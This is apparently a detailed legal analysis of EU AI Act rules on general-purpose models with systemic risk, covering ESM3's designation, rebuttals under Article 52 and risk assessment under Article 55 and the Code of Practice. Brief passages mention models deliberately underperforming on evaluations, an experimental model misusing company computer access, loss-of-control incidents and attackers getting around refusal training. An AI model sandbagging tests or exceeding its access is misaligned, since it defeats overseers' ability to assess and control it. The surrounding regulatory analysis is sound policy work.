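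Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should designate ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. For example, an attacker could test thousands of protein variants on a computer in a fraction of the time laboratory work would take. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that they have not tested them experimentally. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

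Qureshi and colleagues give the training compute of the smallest version of ESM3 as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. This figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version instead. The Commission's formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and about 4.5 × 10²³ for the 98-billion-parameter version, or more if training went through the data more than once. All of these figures are far below 10²⁵ FLOP, but the correction matters because they base their case on the downloadable version, which seems to fall below even the 10²³ FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models.

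#### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Commission can designate only a general-purpose AI model, so ESM3 must first meet the definition in Article 3(63). Qureshi and colleagues find the Act ambiguous on this point. Other software can clearly build on ESM3. The model also performs several tasks, including generating new protein sequences, predicting structures and identifying what a protein does. These count as a "wide range of distinct tasks" only if variety within one science is enough. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that are trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision should count as having significant generality. ESM3 fits that description. However, the typical examples in recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

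The Guidelines make the argument harder to make. ESM3 does not meet the language and image requirement in their rule of thumb, and the Commission's reasons for that requirement mainly concern human language. The Guidelines also exclude a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Guidelines offer no clear path for ESM3.

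Under paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, a model that fails the rule of thumb is still a general-purpose model if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. In its answers from spring 2025, the Commission also accepts that a model can be general while being especially good at tasks in one domain. But EvolutionaryScale could reply that all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and under the current Guidelines the Commission would probably agree. The Commission would need to explain any other conclusion carefully.

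#### The case for equivalence

If ESM3 is a general-purpose model, the argument for designating it is based on two of the criteria in Annex XIII. The first is the type of input and output, for which the annex gives biological sequences as an example. The second is capability, since peer-reviewed work presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. Qureshi and colleagues do not rely on the number of users.

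The first criterion helps Qureshi and colleagues' case but does not prove that lawmakers wanted to cover specialist biology models. General language models can also read and write genetic sequences, and lawmakers may have had those models in mind when they wrote the annex. The argument from capability is also incomplete, because it equates ESM3's high-impact capabilities with the help it could give an attacker, whereas Article 3(64) sets out a comparison between models, not a measure of harm. A better argument would rely on the part of criterion (d) about the state of the art for each kind of input and output. ESM3 could then have equivalent capabilities by being among the best protein models, even if it cannot write ordinary text. However, ESM3 dates from 2024, and the Commission would have to compare it with the models available at the time of its decision.

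The class reading of Article 3(65) suits ESM3 better than the customer-service model. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, so the provider would have an identifiable risk to assess. It would need to examine whether the model helps users design proteins that have dangerous functions or evade vaccines and detection, and how much more a novice could do by combining it with a language model. The Code also requires the provider to assess loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but these have little obvious application to a model that produces only proteins.

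Mitigation would be more difficult. Qureshi and colleagues regard access restrictions as the typical measure, but the smallest version is already public, and EvolutionaryScale cannot recall downloaded copies.

They prefer to combine designation with a revision of the Guidelines, which could drop the language requirement or accept generality within a specialised field. The Commission could take both steps without new legislation. They also suggest amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose, or using other laws, such as export controls on biological models. The Commission should revise the Guidelines first, because otherwise it would be designating a model that appears to fall outside Chapter V under its own published criterion.

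### Designations so far

By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model, whether for equivalent capabilities or impact or because a provider failed to notify. The scientific panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert either, but it has had little time, because the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026. The Commission has been able to designate models on its own initiative since August 2025, but it may have seen little need because many of the most widely used models probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP anyway.

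The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then it had contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. Its members also discussed the scope of their first work on biological and "socio-technical" risks, which could lead the panel to examine models like ESM3 and weaker models with very wide reach.

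## Can a highly capable model be shown to present no systemic risk?

Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act lets a provider argue that its model should not have systemic-risk status even though it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The provider must demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". For models that qualify through their capabilities, this is the only step in classification where a model's actual risk can affect the outcome.

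Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's Guidelines describe two ways to contest a model's classification as one with systemic risk. In a capability argument, the provider denies that its model has high-impact capabilities. In a risk argument, the provider accepts that the model has them but denies that the model presents systemic risks.

Article 52(2) fits arguments about risk better than arguments about capability, because it covers a model that "meets the condition" on high-impact capabilities, and a model without such capabilities does not meet it. The Commission allows capability arguments by treating the compute threshold as the condition the model has met. Recital 112, on Mishcon de Reya's page, supports this reading, because it describes providers contesting the status of a model that meets "the applicable threshold". Without this reading, the law would presume high-impact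 capabilities from training compute and offer no procedure for rebutting the presumption.

Capability arguments rely on the Commission's reasoning, discussed in the previous section, that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic risks. But a model with those capabilities does not necessarily present systemic risks, because the definition in Article 3(65) also requires market impact and potential for spread. The Commission accepts this in paragraph 33, where it says that frontier models "typically present systemic risks" but that there may be exceptions.

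### A mediocre model above the threshold

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, performs badly because its training data were poor. The compute presumption still applies, so its provider makes a capability argument.

The Guidelines ask the provider for benchmark results, or for forecasts if the model does not exist yet. They also strongly advise it to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as architecture, training techniques and expected use of tools. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so it is harder to show that a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP presents no systemic risk than one barely above it.

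In the absence of an official benchmark score for identifying the most advanced models, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest a way to calculate one. They took the results of more than 30 models on four tests and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This gave each test a weight:

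| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To score a model, the regulator would multiply each of its four results by that result's weight, counting a perfect result as 1, then add the products and subtract 5.25. The regulator would choose a reference model on the border of the most advanced group and use its score as the cut-off. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, with a score of 0.99.

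If the disappointing model gets 68% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval, its score is about 0.72. That is below the cut-off, although the model passes the study's preliminary filters, which would exempt clearly weaker models from the full set of tests. These figures are now dated, because frontier models have moved far beyond GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. They recommend updating the tests and the cut-off every six months.

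A provider that wants to avoid systemic-risk status has a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. Under the study's proposal, providers could not train on the test questions to raise or lower their results. If the regulator used the provider's stated methods and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would count. Providers also have a commercial reason not to lower their scores deliberately, because customers see them.

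This provider should succeed because its results are clearly behind the frontier. The harder problem is that many other providers may be able to make the same case. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. In their statement on the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, the chairs who led its drafting called for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption, among other remedies. If most models above the threshold are well behind the frontier, a procedure meant for exceptional cases will have to exempt models that an updated threshold would exclude automatically.

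### Which risk arguments remain

The provider of a frontier model has to show that the model falls outside some other part of the definition of systemic risk. In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that mitigations, whether in place or planned, are "not suitable grounds" for avoiding systemic-risk status. In its view, the model "still poses systemic risks", which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. The provider can use the same safeguards to help meet its duties under Article 55.

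The Guidelines give no example of a risk argument that would succeed. One might succeed for a model that leads on general tests but lacks the abilities that make frontier models dangerous. For example, a company might build a model for mathematics and software and leave biology out of the training data. A high overall score would not reveal this gap, and Hobbhahn and colleagues note that programming tests are no use for assessing biological capabilities. But the provider would have to rule out every systemic risk, and a model that excels at writing software is probably also good at finding security flaws in it.

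It is also unclear whether leaving biology out of the training data is a characteristic of the model or a mitigation. The Guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to capabilities, which suggests it is a characteristic. However, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists "data cleaning" among the safeguards for a different part of the Act, alongside refusal training and output filters. A workable test would be whether the model lacks the ability or has it but safeguards block its use. If experts with full access to the model cannot get useful biological help from it, the provider can fairly call the omission a characteristic.

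Another provider might sell its model only to a few industrial firms and argue that it has no significant impact on the Union market. This argument is weaker because, under Article 3(65), such an impact can result from harm to public health or security as well as from the model's reach, and a single customer could cause that harm. The restriction also looks like a mitigation if the provider could admit new customers next month.

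A more promising argument is that the model is no more dangerous than older ones. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities:

- **The category of risk must be specific to the frontier.** This would exclude many familiar dangers, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk must be significantly higher at the frontier.** Help with biological weapons would qualify if the best models gave attackers much more of it than older models did.
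- **The risk must arise from capabilities that frontier models have, even if weaker models share them.** Ordinary text generation would then be enough, so large-scale discrimination could qualify.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. That reading fits recital 110 and the Act's definition of risk, both of which treat risk as a matter of degree. It also helps providers, because if a frontier model gives attackers roughly the same help as older models, that risk is not systemic, however serious it is in absolute terms. To use this argument without relying on mitigations, a provider would have to compare the models with their safeguards removed.

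A provider could also argue that society has adapted, but this would be a poor argument under Article 52(2). Erben and colleagues observe that a capability may become less risky as people build resilience or use other AI models for defence. Such adaptation is a good reason to revise the compute threshold. However, it is a change in the world rather than one of the model's "specific characteristics", and the argument would apply equally to every model with similar capabilities.

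### Whether capability settles classification

Hacker and colleagues maintain that high-impact capabilities alone cannot give a model systemic-risk status. Their argument has four steps:

1. At first glance, Article 51(1) seems to make high-impact capabilities sufficient.
2. On that reading, a frontier model would have the status even if it presented no systemic risk, for example because of near-perfect guardrails.
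3. Article 3(65) makes high-impact capabilities only one element of systemic risk.
4. In light of the purpose and structure of the rules, a model must therefore also exhibit systemic risk to have the status under Article 51.

Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act is clearer than the opening step suggests. It says a model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", and point (a) mentions only capabilities. Lawmakers could easily have added a requirement of actual risk there. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, also separates classification from actual risk. It complains that the draft Code confused the capability-based criteria for systemic-risk status with the actual risks that providers must assess.

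Article 52(2) provides an exception for models without systemic risk, so there is no need to read an extra condition into Article 51(1). The second step would be a serious objection if the Act had no such exception.

Article 52 still gives Hacker and colleagues better support than the provisions they rely on. Under paragraph 2, a model that presents no systemic risks "therefore should not be classified" as having systemic risk, so the absence of risk is a reason to withhold the status. Paragraph 1 also allows the Commission to designate a model "presenting systemic risks" if it has not been notified of the model. But the absence of risk is an exception that the provider must prove. If the provider fails, the model "shall be considered" to have the status under paragraph 3, and the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

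Recital 111, as published by the European Commission, says that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". Taken alone, that wording makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for a finding of systemic risk. However, the recital also describes the compute threshold as creating a presumption, which recital 112 allows the provider to rebut in exceptional cases.

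Paragraph 40 of the Guidelines is compatible with part of Hacker and colleagues' view. In it, the Commission considers the possibility that a model presents no systemic risks "despite having high-impact capabilities", so it does not treat capability as conclusive evidence of systemic risk. It rejects only the use of mitigations to prove that a model presents no such risk.

Hacker and colleagues are therefore right that capability is not sufficient for systemic risk, but their conclusion about Article 51 goes too far. A model with high-impact capabilities is classified as a model with systemic risk unless its provider establishes an exception. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as "poorly understood". If the Commission had to prove actual risk, the provider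 would benefit from that uncertainty, but because the provider must prove the exception, the model stays classified when the evidence is unclear.

### A frontier model with near-perfect safeguards

A hypothetical model leads every major benchmark. Without safeguards, it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Its safeguards make it refuse all but one in 100,000 requests for such help, and outside testers have found no reliable way around them. Its other dangerous abilities are equally well guarded.

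This model could fall outside Article 51 on Hacker and colleagues' reading, because it has the capabilities but does not exhibit systemic risk. Its provider would then have only the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. On the Commission's reading, it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its provider must comply with Article 55. The safeguards then matter only in assessing whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

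The provider has a respectable case under the wording of the Act. Risk depends partly on the probability of harm, and good safeguards reduce that probability. Paragraph 40's statement that the model "still poses systemic risks" is correct if it refers to inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, but may be wrong if it refers to residual risk, the risk that remains afterwards. Article 52(2) does not specify which to use and does not exclude mitigations. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so it is arguably as much a "specific characteristic" of the model as its size.

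The purpose of the rules favours the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and if successful mitigation removed the status, the provider would no longer have that duty. It could then stop looking for new ways around the safeguards while attackers continued to look for them. Article 55 would also no longer require it to protect the model against theft, and a thief could retrain a stolen copy to stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission could require the provider to notify it again if the safeguards failed, but a provider that had stopped testing might not notice the failure.

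A further practical difficulty is that providers usually have to notify the Commission before training, when the safeguards are only planned and cannot yet be tested for a failure rate of one in 100,000.

The Digital Omnibus adds a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Its Recital 12 explains that the ban covers a system not intended for this purpose only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Lawmakers therefore made the scope of this ban depend on safeguards, but left Article 52 unchanged in the same regulation.

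This is only modest evidence of what they meant in Article 52, because the two rules create different incentives. A provider that removes its safeguards against intimate images brings its system within the ban, so it has reason to keep them. If a frontier model escaped Article 55 because of its safeguards, its provider would no longer have the main duty to maintain them. The Commission reaches the better result, but this reasoning supports it better than the statement that the model still poses systemic risks. The Court of Justice could still disagree.

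### Proof and delay

The provider must produce the evidence to rebut the compute presumption. For capability arguments, the European Commission will ask whether the provider has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52, suggests that the evidence must be clear, so a benchmark result just below the frontier would probably not be enough.

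The Guidelines do not apply this formula to risk arguments, so the provider must meet the test in Article 52 itself and "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. This is probably harder than casting clear doubt on a presumption, because the provider has to prove that the risks are absent.

Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider may also see the Commission's file, subject to the protection of confidential information. The Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the argument, but neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines set a deadline for its decision.

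The lack of a deadline matters because contesting the status does not suspend the provider's duties. Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model notifies the Commission and sends its arguments on 15 March, then starts training on 1 May. With 10,000 chips running at the speed in the earlier example, training passes 10²⁵ FLOP around 24 May. If the Commission has not decided by then, the provider must start complying with Article 55. If it has signed the Code, it must also confirm its safety and security framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks, by 12 April, four weeks after notification.

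The duties apply from 24 May whether or not the Commission accepts the arguments in September. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. This is odd when the provider has won a capability argument, because a model that never had high-impact capabilities never actually met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The Commission seems to treat the presumption as binding until it decides otherwise, so a provider that ignores Article 55 in the meantime takes a risk even if its argument is good.

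Acceptance is also conditional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, for example because further training brings a mediocre model up to the frontier. It must also do so if it learns that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision and classify the model as one with systemic risk.

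### When a model falls behind

Under Article 52(2), a provider may present its arguments against systemic-risk status "with its notification". A company might expect to build a frontier model, notify the Commission without contesting that status, and then find the model less capable than it had hoped. The Act does not expressly allow it to present arguments later.

A highly capable model may keep its systemic-risk status after better models appear. Its training compute never falls, so the presumption continues to apply while the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Guidelines refer to the most advanced models "at the time of notification" and describe no procedure for removing the status when a notified model later falls behind. The provider could ask the Commission to reconsider, but it is unclear whether the Commission would have to respond. Hacker and colleagues, however, criticise the Act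 because models can lose the status when better ones appear, even if their risks have not changed. Hobbhahn and colleagues likewise expect some models to stop having high-impact capabilities as the cut-off rises.

Article 52(5) allows later reassessment, but only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) for equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and it submits the request through EU SEND, according to the European Commission. The Commission must take the request into account, but it may decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

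For example, the Commission might designate the customer-service model from the previous section because 20,000 businesses use it. If most of them moved to a competitor over the following year, the provider would have a new and objective reason for reassessment. It could not use this procedure to argue that the Commission had originally miscounted the businesses, because that reason would not be new. Better safeguards would probably not help either, because the Commission reassesses models against the criteria in Annex XIII, none of which concerns safeguards.

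A provider that fails to notify the Commission of its model can lose both of the Act's express procedures for contesting systemic-risk status. It misses the chance to submit arguments with a timely notification. If the Commission then designates the model because of that failure, the provider cannot obtain reassessment either, because the designation falls under Article 52(1) and paragraph 47 of the Guidelines limits reassessment to designations under Article 52(4).

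## What the provider must assess under Article 55

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act imposes four duties. The broadest, in point (b), is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the other three largely support it. Model evaluation under point (a) supplies evidence, because its purpose includes "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The serious incidents that a provider tracks under point (c) can show that its assessment was wrong. Cybersecurity under point (d) addresses the specific danger that somebody steals the model or tampers with it.

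### What the wording adds to the classification test

Point (b) covers "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Article 51(1)(a) concerns only the model's capabilities and has no equivalent for most of this wording.

"Possible" means that the provider must investigate before anyone knows whether there is a risk. A provider that looks carefully and finds nothing has done its duty, but failing to look is a breach even if the model turns out to be harmless. Other provisions narrow the word, which taken literally would cover every conceivable disaster. Article 3(65) refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Article 56(2)(d), reproduced on myctrl.tools' *Article 56.2(d)* page, requires a code's measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take into account "their severity and probability".

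Article 55 also requires the provider to assess the sources of systemic risk. In the Code, a source is any factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. Sources include the model's capabilities and tendencies, the tools it can use and the number of its users. The provider must therefore consider reach in its assessment, even if the model was classified as having systemic risk only because of its training compute. Two models with the same compute and test scores can have very different sources of risk, for example if one only answers questions and the other operates software inside thousands of companies.

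Article 55 requires the provider to assess systemic risks from a model's development, placing on the market and use, so the assessment covers more than the finished product. During development, a thief could copy the model's parameters, or an experimental version could misuse its access to the company's computers. When the model is placed on the market, the method of release matters because anyone who can download a model can try to remove its safeguards. Use includes what customers do with the model and, under the Code, what the provider does with it.

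Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. That warning is open to dispute for a model that will never be released, since the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. For a model intended for release, "development" plainly covers the in-house stage.

### When the provider must assess

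Recital 114, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, calls for evaluation of the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and continuous assessment throughout its lifecycle. In paragraphs 22 to 24 of the Guidelines, the Commission treats the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. The lifecycle includes any later changes the provider makes to the model, before or after release. A version fine-tuned by the same provider is therefore still the same model and may well need a new assessment, though not a new classification.

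A model's lifecycle can begin slightly before its systemic-risk status does. In the earlier example, the 400-billion-parameter model trains for about three weeks before it passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap makes little difference for providers that have signed the Code, because their safety and security frameworks are due before training starts.

The Commission expects providers to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two levels of assessment for this. The lighter level is a set of quick, often automated evaluations at "trigger points" that the provider chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger point might be a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development or access for a wider group of users.

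The provider must carry out the full assessment before the model goes on the market, and repeat it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It must also repeat the assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the provider repeats the assessment because of a deliberate change, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the assessment before it releases the change. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

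### Identifying a risk

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model turns out to be good at finding security flaws in software, and its provider wants to release it on 1 October. The Code does not prescribe any of the test results, tiers or sums of money in this example.

The provider has set a trigger point at every 10²⁵ FLOP of training. In mid-June, at 2 × 10²⁵, automated tests show the model solving far more hacking exercises than the provider had forecast. Under the Code, the provider must consider such results and, if they warrant it, assess the risk more deeply. It decides to begin its full assessment of cyber risks at once.

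To identify systemic risks under Commitment 2 of the Code, the provider must list the risks that the model might pose, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. It must also include the four specified systemic risks, regardless of the outcome of that process. Cyber offence is one of the four, so the provider in the example would have to assess it even if the June results had been poor.

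For each risk, the provider then develops scenarios of how the harm might occur. In one, a criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to break into the software that many European hospitals share, and demands a ransom. In another, a skilled group uses it to attack many more targets at once than its members could alone. The first scenario depends on how much the model helps beginners and the second on how much work it can do without supervision, so the provider needs to test both.

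### Analysing the risk

Under Commitment 3, the provider first gathers information that does not depend on the model. It might study past attacks on hospitals, interview security experts and check what rival models can already do. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, the new model adds less risk.

The provider must next evaluate the model itself. The testers need to find out what a determined attacker could get from it, so they must match the skills and resources of the attackers in the scenario. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well, unless the provider has searched properly and found no qualified ones. The European Commission's *Requirements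 for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a report on an AI Office workshop about what makes these evaluators qualified and independent.

Test scores do not measure how much harm a model will cause. In a report on safety benchmarks, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) argues that evaluating systemic risk has to go beyond traditional capability assessments. It proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, but acknowledges that these benchmarks are still in development.

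The Code fills this gap with risk modelling, in which the provider traces the steps from the model to the harm. In the hospital scenario, the criminals must gain access to the model, get useful help from it, find a flaw, break in and avoid detection for long enough to do damage. The model may make some of these steps much easier and leave others as hard as before.

The provider must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, the two elements of risk in Article 3(2). It may use a simple rating, such as "moderate", or a range of figures. In the example, it estimates that without safeguards there is a 5–10% annual chance of an attack causing €100–500 million of damage. Such figures depend on many uncertain judgements. The classification test does not require an estimate of this kind.

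### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision to proceed

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. For the four specified systemic risks, it must use systemic risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, but may also include other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached, so that the provider decides in advance what it would consider more dangerous. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

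The provider in the example has three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do | How the provider measures it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a trained person with routine security work | Solves half of a set of basic exercises |
| 2 | Help a beginner carry out attacks that normally need a specialist | Solves half of a set of specialist exercises |
| 3 | Attack a well-defended network from start to finish by itself | Succeeds in one of ten attempts on a simulated network |

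The model solves 95% of the basic exercises and 44% of the specialist ones, and fails all ten attempts on the simulated network. It has reached only tier 1 on the raw scores. But the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk's sources, the assessment and the safeguards. The testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, for instance, or customers may later connect it to better tools. The provider has set its margin at ten percentage points, so it treats any score above 40% as reaching tier 2.

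Its framework allows the release of a tier 2 model only if the yearly chance of such an attack is below 2%. At 5–10%, the risk is unacceptable, and the provider may not proceed. It must add mitigations and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance decision. It trains the model to refuse to help with attacks, monitors use for signs of abuse and reserves the advanced security functions for vetted customers. After testers have tried to defeat these measures, the provider lowers its estimate to 0.5–1%, leaves the severity unchanged and judges the risk acceptable.

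The overall risk could still be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable on its own. If the model posed four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one occurring would be almost 4%. A provider that accepts each risk separately also has to justify accepting them together.

The provider must continue to assess risk after release. If a security firm discovers in December that criminals have found a way around the refusals, the provider has reason to doubt its estimate and must reassess the risk. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the provider must reduce it to an acceptable level, which may require restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

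### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 55(1) requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how far. The Code requires them to reduce those risks to an "acceptable" level, a term that Article 55(1) does not use, and lets each provider define what is acceptable. The organisation ALLAI objects to this in *GPAI Code of Practice*, its analysis of the Code's final text, arguing that tiers and "acceptable" systemic risks add a new category to the Act and create a dangerous sliding scale.

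The objection to the concept of acceptable risk is weak, because hardly any useful technology is free of risk and Article 9 of the Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". There is a stronger objection to letting providers set the level themselves. A competitor of the provider in the example could choose a limit of 5% instead of 2%, and the Code contains no figure that would rule this out. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Code requires measurable tiers but does not specify how much risk a provider may accept at each tier.

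According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), the main protection is that providers must define their tiers in advance, so they cannot relax their standards when a release is at stake. This does constrain providers, but CSET somewhat overstates how much, because the Code lets them update their frameworks. A provider that raised its limit from 2% to 5% in September would have to record the change, explain it and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office could then challenge the change, but it would have little time to do so before a release in October.

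According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires providers to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider is presumed to have done this properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. This separation makes it harder for the person who wants to launch the model to decide alone that it is safe enough.

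Many smaller choices also affect the result, such as which tests to treat as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible. The Code already partly addresses this problem. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, though not to the public.

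### What an acceptable result changes

In the example, the provider may release its model on 1 October because it has found the risks acceptable. The model is still classified as having systemic risk, as it was in August, when the cyber risk was unacceptable.

The model is also still in tier 2, because it can solve 44% of the specialist exercises once someone removes its safeguards. Only the estimate of the remaining risk has fallen. Tiers therefore bring back capability as a proxy for danger, but in a more useful form than in Article 51, because each tier concerns one kind of harm and, unlike the level for high-impact capabilities, does not change when a competitor releases a better model.

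To avoid systemic-risk status under Article 52(2), a provider must show that its model presents no systemic risk, not merely that the risk is acceptable. The provider in the example has found a systemic risk and reduced it with mitigations, so its assessment is evidence against a claim that the risk is absent.

### Relief for similarly safe or safer models

The Code reduces the assessment work for some models that keep their systemic-risk status. Appendix 2 allows a provider to compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

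A new model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model for a given risk if three conditions hold. First, the provider foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could occur. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially affect the risk. Third, no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, is likely to make the new one materially more dangerous.

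Suppose the provider trains a cheaper model the following spring, with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It solves 35% of the specialist exercises, compared with 44% for the older model, and has the same safeguards. It probably qualifies for cyber offence, in which case the provider needs no independent external evaluation of that risk and need not give outside researchers free access to study the model for it after release. But if the cheaper model is more persuasive in conversation, the provider still needs external evaluators for harmful manipulation. The model might not qualify for cyber offence if the provider let anyone download it, because users could then remove the safeguards.

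If a model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to update its report to the AI Office every six months or publish a summary of it. CSET criticises the Code's limits on publication, saying they significantly reduce public scrutiny.

The provider must still identify the risks of the cheaper model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must also monitor the reference model. If the December discovery showed that this older model was no longer safe enough to serve as a reference, the provider would have six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

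These rules require less of a provider that points to its safeguards and shows that its model is no more dangerous than an older one. This kind of argument rarely succeeds against classification. One weakness of the rules is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, so gaps in what the provider knew about the old model may carry over to the new one.

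### The exemption from security measures

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download.

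The exemption depends on other companies' decisions. If a competitor releases a stronger model for download, the provider in the example may drop the Code's security measures for its own model, even though that model has not changed. The provider would still have to assess cyber offence and the other systemic risks, and keep its safety mitigations.

The Code does not explain how to compare capabilities. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at mathematics and general knowledge but better at designing proteins, and a thief might want it for that reason. Since signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, the safer reading is that the model must be inferior in every capability that matters to those risks.

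Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption. It requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for every model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. A provider could argue that very little protection is adequate when a better model is free to download. This argument is persuasive for theft but much less so for sabotage, because an intruder who secretly altered a widely used model could harm its users even if better models were free. A provider that is exempt under the Code would therefore be unwise to leave its model unprotected.

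## How the Code of Practice sorts systemic risks

The Code names cyber offence as a systemic risk, so identifying the cyber risk in the previous section's example took no judgement. For most other risks, the signatory has to decide whether they are systemic. Appendix 1 of the Code guides that decision. Its four parts cover the types of risk, their nature, their sources and a short list of risks that every signatory must assess.

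### The parts of Appendix 1

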